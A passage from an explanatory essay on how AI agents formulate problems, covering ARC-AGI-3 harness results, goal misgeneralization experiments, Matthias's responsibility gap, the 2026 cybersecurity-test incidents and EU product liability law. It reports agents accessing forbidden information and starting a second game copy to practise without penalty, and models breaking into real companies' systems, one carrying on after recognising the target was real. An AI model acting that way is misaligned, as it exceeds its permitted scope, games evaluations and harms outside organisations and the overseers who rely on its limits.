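up to a maximum of 1, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels count for more. The formula counts only actions in the game, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. A total of 62.7% could mean that it completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or that it did very well on some levels and failed others.

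The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%. In April, a revised version of ARC Prize's paper put the best score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

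That result came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. On the same day, ARC Prize published a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. The highest effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000, because Astra needed fewer actions.

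### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol's results depend heavily on its harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retains the model's reasoning and condenses its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out again what it had already learned. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) put the same model in a harness built around world models, and Rodionov used it in an agent that checks its program by replay.

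| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone, in ARC Prize's evaluation | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| World-model harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| Rodionov's agent with replay, at the two highest efforts | Every level, with about 99% efficiency |

All of these figures except OpenAI's are for the 25 public games. The Decoder compares OpenAI's 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%, which would be almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI says its scores tripled. An increase from 13.3% fits better, so OpenAI's figure probably comes from the public games too. If so, it isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2% on the official leaderboard.

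A harness can also contain the designer's knowledge of a particular game. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In response to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. This is a reasonable rule for comparing models. In studying problem formulation, though, even a general setting counts as something people supplied, and it evidently matters a great deal whether an agent can keep the model it has built.

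### Whether writing the model down as a program helps

An earlier agent, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), combined several techniques, so nobody could tell which ones helped. Rodionov therefore compared four versions. All could write and run code, but they had different instructions:

- **Text:** keep a written description of the game.
- **Program:** also keep a working program that models the game.
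- **Simplified:** also respond to regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- **Checked:** also use the supplied templates and replay the program against the record.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each combination of model and reasoning effort. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
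| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Checking gave the highest score in every row, though sometimes by a tiny margin, and it used far more computing. A program without checks scored lower than plain text in three of the four rows. The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of method. Plain text improved by 38 points from the top row to the bottom one, while the methods within each row differed by less than 15 points. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

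These differences are uncertain because each condition had only one run and a single game can be worth up to 4 points. The comparison also can't separate the effect of replay from that of the templates that came with it. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web searches after an agent in an earlier setup accessed information it wasn't supposed to have. Another agent had apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could practise without penalty.

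The results suggest that a strong language model can formulate this kind of problem well enough in words. Programs and checks are more useful when the model is weaker or when a designer wants to inspect what the agent has learned.

### What the games leave out

The games test whether an agent can find a hidden winning condition, which is easier than finding out what a person wants. The game correctly signals when the agent completes a level, so Rodionov's agent can check its idea of the goal, as well as of the rules, by confirming that its program counts past wins as wins. The greenhouse designer's robot gets no such signal about whether the penalty for a dry bed should be 2 or 3.

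Much of the task model is also fixed in advance. The agent has a list of actions and an exact view of the grid. If it loses, it can restart the level, which uses up some actions, whereas a robot that kills the plants can't bring them back. Some harnesses also supply the general aim. *VISTA* (2026), for example, prompts the agent to complete the game in as few actions as possible, keep a compact model that it can revise, and state what it expects before each move. High scores are therefore good evidence that agents can learn the rules of a small, predictable world, but much weaker evidence that they can handle noisy sensors, lasting damage or a goal that exists only in someone's mind.

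### Where the designer's assumptions go

When an agent learns its own problem formulation, the designer's assumptions move into the architecture, the training data and the training signal, where they are harder to see. Anyone who reads the assumption "θ is 0.2 or 0.6" can ask whether θ might be 0.45, but no one can tell from a network's weights which kinds of soil it will fail to distinguish.

Rodionov summarises an ARC Prize analysis that examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found signs of such hidden assumptions. Some agents applied an unsuitable idea from a familiar game. Others noticed what an action did in one place but didn't infer a correct general rule, or completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones.

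The Decoder's report on Opus 5 describes a similar pattern on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have brought them from its training. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. A guess from training acts as a prior, which saves an agent time if it is right and misleads the agent if it is wrong.

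### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Training can also give an agent the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Suppose the greenhouse robot learns from a camera, on beds where dry soil is always pale and moist soil is always dark. A robot that keeps the soil dark earns the same reward on those beds as one that keeps it moist, so the reward doesn't separate the two goals. If the designer later fills the bed with black compost, the robot that learned to keep the soil dark will never water it.

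In a well-known early experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often ignored the coin. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tried to prevent it in experiments with a simulated mouse and cheese.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, a partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided obstacles and followed its new partner from one wrong sphere to the next, losing reward each time. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside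 down, it got stuck. Standing still would have earned more than following the new partner, so in this case the agent's competence made the result worse.

Shah and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if its behaviour can be seen as performing some task well. They don't claim that the agent represents the goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent can still do what the designer intended, or could learn to with a little tuning, because otherwise the problem is a lack of ability.

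The same thing can happen without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which the computer asked for the two unknown values in an arithmetic problem and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples fitted both the rule "ask for what you need" and the rule "always ask something first".

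These experiments used small agents and a language model that is now old, and the 2025 experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues used simple grids. Together, they show that a designer can't infer the learned goal from good results in training, but they don't show how often current frontier models learn wrong goals.

### Whether broader assumptions help

Defenders of learned formulations can reply that every agent makes assumptions, and that broad ones are less likely to exclude the truth. Suppose that in another greenhouse, whether the soil dries depends only on three yes-or-no facts: whether the day was hot, whether the vents were open and whether the robot watered. These facts can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A designer who assumes that at most one fact matters allows only eight of these rules. If the soil dries only after hot days with open vents, none of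 those eight rules is correct, but a robot that considers all 256 has the correct one in its hypothesis space.

The broader robot needs more evidence, however. After it has seen five of the eight combinations, eight rules still fit perfectly. For each unseen combination, half of these rules predict dry soil and half predict moist soil. Until the robot sees the remaining combinations, its choice of rule depends on a built-in preference, such as one for simple rules. The designer's assumptions still affect what the robot does, but now more data can correct them.

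The reply is therefore a good one for facts about the environment but a weaker one for goals. The robot could see every combination of heat, vents and watering without learning whether the designer cares about the soil's colour or its moisture. To learn this, it needs rewards or corrections from situations where the two goals differ.

Broader training can supply these. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields to destroy the monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this, because the agent then spent time in a world without monsters. But the designer has to know which situations matter or include them by luck.

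Continued learning can also correct a goal, though sometimes only after the agent has done serious damage. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down nearly the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave more trees standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't regrow once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree and had no way to recover.

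An agent may also fail to use the evidence it has. The agent that followed its partner between the spheres could observe its own reward, so it saw the penalty each time it entered a wrong sphere. It could have stopped following and explored for itself. But following had always worked in training when there was a partner to follow, so the agent had never needed to treat a penalty as a reason to stop.

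## Who is responsible when the formulation is wrong

An agent may get its training data from one company, its architecture from another and its instructions from a customer. If it then does harm, responsibility for that harm can be causal, moral or legal. The causal question is whose contribution made the difference. The moral question is whether anyone deserves blame or owes the injured person an explanation, and the legal question is who has to pay. The answers can differ. For example, a greenhouse designer might cause a loss through a false claim about θ that any expert would have made, deserve no blame, and still owe a customer compensation.

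### Correcting one component at a time

A simple way to test whether one component of the system caused a loss is to correct it, leave the rest alone, and see whether the loss remains. When θ is 0.45, the greenhouse robot with two candidate values ends up watering every morning, which incurs 0.1 more loss than waiting.

| Component | Correction | Extra loss each morning in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
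| Hypothesis space | Add 0.45 to the list | 0 |
| Prior weights on 0.2 and 0.6 | Try any split that leaves both values possible | 0.1 |
| Inference | None needed, because the robot applies Bayes' rule correctly | 0.1 |
| Reward | None needed | 0.1 |
| Sensor and observation model | None needed | 0.1 |

Only changing the hypothesis space removes the loss, so the fault is in the designer's claim about θ, not in the robot's inference. Dennis's misspecification error is a version of this test that corrects only the designer's claims.

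The test requires a standard of correctness for each component. The robot would also wait if it used minimax regret over the range from 0.2 to 0.6, but that doesn't mean Bayes' rule is at fault, because the robot applied it correctly. Someone could still criticise the designer for choosing Bayes' rule, or for not making the robot check its predictions, but they would have to show what a competent designer would have done, which the test can't establish.

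### When the test gives no single answer

Suppose an agronomist sets θ to 0.6 when its true value is 0.45, and a programmer sets the penalty for a dry bed to 3 when it should be 2.

| θ in the model | Penalty in the model | Loss from waiting, by the robot's calculation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | Water |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1.35 | Water |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | Water |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.9 | Wait |

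If you correct only one of the two mistakes, the robot still waters, so each person can truthfully say that their own mistake made no difference. But if you start from the correct model and add either mistake alone, the robot also waters, so each mistake is enough to cause the watering.

Smaller mistakes sometimes do harm only when combined. If the agronomist writes 0.48 and the programmer writes 2.2, the robot calculates a loss of about 1.06 from waiting, so it waters. Correcting either number would make it wait. The test now implicates both people, but it doesn't determine how they should share the loss.

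A robot can learn a wrong model from someone else's accurate data. Suppose the designer buys a record of 100 nights from another grower, and the robot learns θ from it once, before starting work. The grower made the record in a hot summer, when 60 of the nights were dry, so the robot learns 0.6. A record from the right season would have prevented the loss, but every reading in this one is accurate, and the grower never claimed that it would suit another greenhouse. By using the record, the designer implicitly claimed that the coming nights would resemble the recorded ones, and that claim was false. If the grower had sold the record as typical of the whole year, the grower would bear much more of the fault.

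With goal misgeneralization, there may be no false statement to correct at all, because every reward and every training example can be right.

Kenton and colleagues avoid these disputes by defining any misspecification, even one in the training data, as the designer's mistake. This makes it clear who should fix the problem, but it doesn't show that the designer deserves blame, since there are some mistakes nobody could reasonably have noticed.

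### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can justly take the blame for some of what learning machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

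Matthias gives five reasons why this arrangement breaks down for learning machines:

1. As programming moves from written instructions to neural networks and evolved software, programmers lose the ability to check the finished program for errors.
2. The machine's behaviour depends more and more on the place where it operates, which the programmer doesn't control.
3. To adapt to new situations, the machine has to keep learning while in use, and it will make mistakes as it learns.
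4. People often can't supervise the machine as it runs, because it has more information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks like traffic control and automated medical diagnosis.

The first four premises imply that neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to be responsible. The fifth rules out giving up the machines. In one of his examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimize average waiting times, but couldn't have predicted this wait.

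The premises don't fit every learning agent. The two-value greenhouse robot learns in use, but its designer could have calculated in advance how it would behave at θ = 0.45. A large neural network fits the first premise much better. But the third premise is weaker if the developer stops training the network before release, because the developer can then test the same version that customers will use.

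Matthias's most doubtful step is from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of responsibility. He accepts that a manufacturer might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, but dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee that a particular lift will work properly. But people are often held responsible for risks they know only as rates. A drug company can't predict which patients will react badly, yet most people would blame it if it knew that one in a thousand would and didn't warn anyone.

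### Replies to the argument

One reply is that designers are responsible for the decision to let a machine learn, even if they can't predict what it will learn. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it covers much of what an injured person would complain about. A greenhouse designer who can't predict a learning robot's behaviour can still cap the water it uses, test it on many beds and add an alarm. If they do none of this and the robot floods the greenhouse, they are to blame for taking the risk. If they take every reasonable precaution and explain the remaining risk, a flood could still happen even though they may have done nothing wrong, so the reply only partly closes the gap.

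Another reply is that "responsibility" covers several things, which can be missing separately and need different remedies:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain to those affected what the system did and why.
- **Public accountability:** a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens.
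- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use the system don't see preventing harm as their job, or aren't able to do it.

Suppose a city parks department's learning robot floods a community garden. Good logs would help the department explain the flood to the gardeners, even if nobody deserved blame. Assigning an employee to inspect the robot every week might have prevented the flood. A compensation fund would pay for the plants but would not help the department explain what happened.

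Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that if someone was careless, that person is to blame, and if nobody was, the harm was an accident and blaming someone would be unjust. Matthias accepts that such accidents happen. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common. Sellers also profit from these machines, which is a good reason to make them pay for injuries but isn't evidence that they did anything wrong. The sceptics therefore have the better argument about blame. Injured people still need compensation and an explanation, and society can require both without blaming anyone.

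If nobody can write a correct specification for a system, its failures shouldn't be blamed on its users. Dennis draws an analogy with fighter jets, whose manufacturer can attribute some crashes to "pilot error", but that excuse stops being credible well before the jet becomes impossible for anyone to fly. Dennis doesn't offer a theory of blame, but the analogy also undermines the defence that the user should have said more. Yang and colleagues found that models met stated requirements less reliably as the list grew, so even a user who specified everything might not get what they asked for.

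### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a security company, supplied the test environments, and the models weren't supposed to have internet access.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The model's task was to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. This was a misspecification, because the environment did have internet access, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompt also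 underspecified the task by setting no limits on where the model could look.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. It even took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.
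- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The component test doesn't identify a single fault here.

| Component | Correction | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Remove the internet access | The model couldn't have reached real systems |
| Claim in the prompt | Tell the model that it has internet access | Might have changed its behaviour, according to Anthropic |
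| Limits in the prompt | State which systems are in scope | Would probably have kept the model off the internet, according to Anthropic |
| Checks and monitoring | Test the connections beforehand and watch the logs | Could have exposed the problem sooner |
| Model's response | Stop when the target appears to be real | Would have limited the harm |

Nobody has rerun the tests with these corrections, so every effect except the first is a judgement. If those judgements are right, the faults were like the agronomist's and the programmer's smaller mistakes, where correcting either one would have been enough.

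The companies described the fault differently. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and said that precautions on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was making a commitment about repairs without admitting sole fault. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* reported that Anthropic had blamed Irregular, which goes further than Anthropic's own words.

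Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone was blunter, blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). His statement gave the cause of the internet access but not what the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had been told about its environment. Meta also promised a full retrospective (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

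Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, put this down to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI were all part of the same issue. OpenAI's models had also been told that they were in a simulation, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, cited a misunderstanding with Irregular. (OpenAI's earlier Hugging Face incident was different, because those models broke out of an isolated environment.)

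Irregular said it told the developers in late July. Anthropic said it found its own three incidents and notified Irregular on 27 July. Who noticed first matters morally because it is evidence of who was checking.

Constantin concludes that the incidents are better evidence of how companies manage suppliers than of what the models can do, since a model that behaves aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise calls for. This fairly describes how the runs began, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept going after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped unprompted, but acknowledges that three incidents in different scenarios aren't a controlled comparison. It was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

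These incidents are poor examples of Matthias's gap because people wrote a false statement into the prompt and failed to check it, and both were within their control. Responsibility is hard to assign because several companies had enough control to prevent the harm, so each could blame another.

### Product liability for learning systems

EU law largely avoids the question of blame for defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable without fault. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, so a manufacturer can't escape liability just by arguing, as Matthias's lift company might, that it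 did nothing wrong.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the product left their control. This defence is much weaker for software, because the directive's recitals treat a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that the defence doesn't cover defects from software within that control, including updates and the lack of necessary safety updates. A company that can still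 update a learning robot would therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned its dangerous habit after the sale.

The burden of proof stays with the injured person, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. In some circumstances, including when the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, unless the company proves otherwise. This matters for the component test because an injured customer usually can't rerun a neural network with different training data, while its manufacturer may be able to.

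The directive compensates only people, not organisations, and covers only some kinds of loss.

| Case | Kind of harm | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A learning robot pet injures a child (another of Matthias's examples) | Personal injury | Yes, if the robot is defective |
| A learning lift makes an executive miss a meeting | Purely financial loss | No |
| A watering robot kills a home gardener's plants | Damage to private property | Yes, if the robot is defective |
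| A watering robot kills a commercial grower's plants | Damage to property used only for business | No |
| A model enters a company's systems during a test | Harm to an organisation | No |

People and companies can still claim for the excluded losses under contracts or other national laws, where these allow it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves an AI agent's losses with the client.

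Manufacturers could also use a version of Matthias's argument as a defence. They can sometimes avoid liability for a "development risk", a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that member states may depart from this defence only under tight conditions. Courts will have to decide whether the defence covers harmful behaviour that a system learned. A manufacturer that knew such systems sometimes learn harmful behaviour would have a weaker case, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular behaviour that caused the harm.

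The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. Member states must write the new directive into national law, and progress has been uneven. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

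The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to bring claims that do require proof of fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted the rules to cover testing and development too, which could include cases like the misconfigured tests.

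Italy has introduced AI liability rules on its own. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from the liability insurer.
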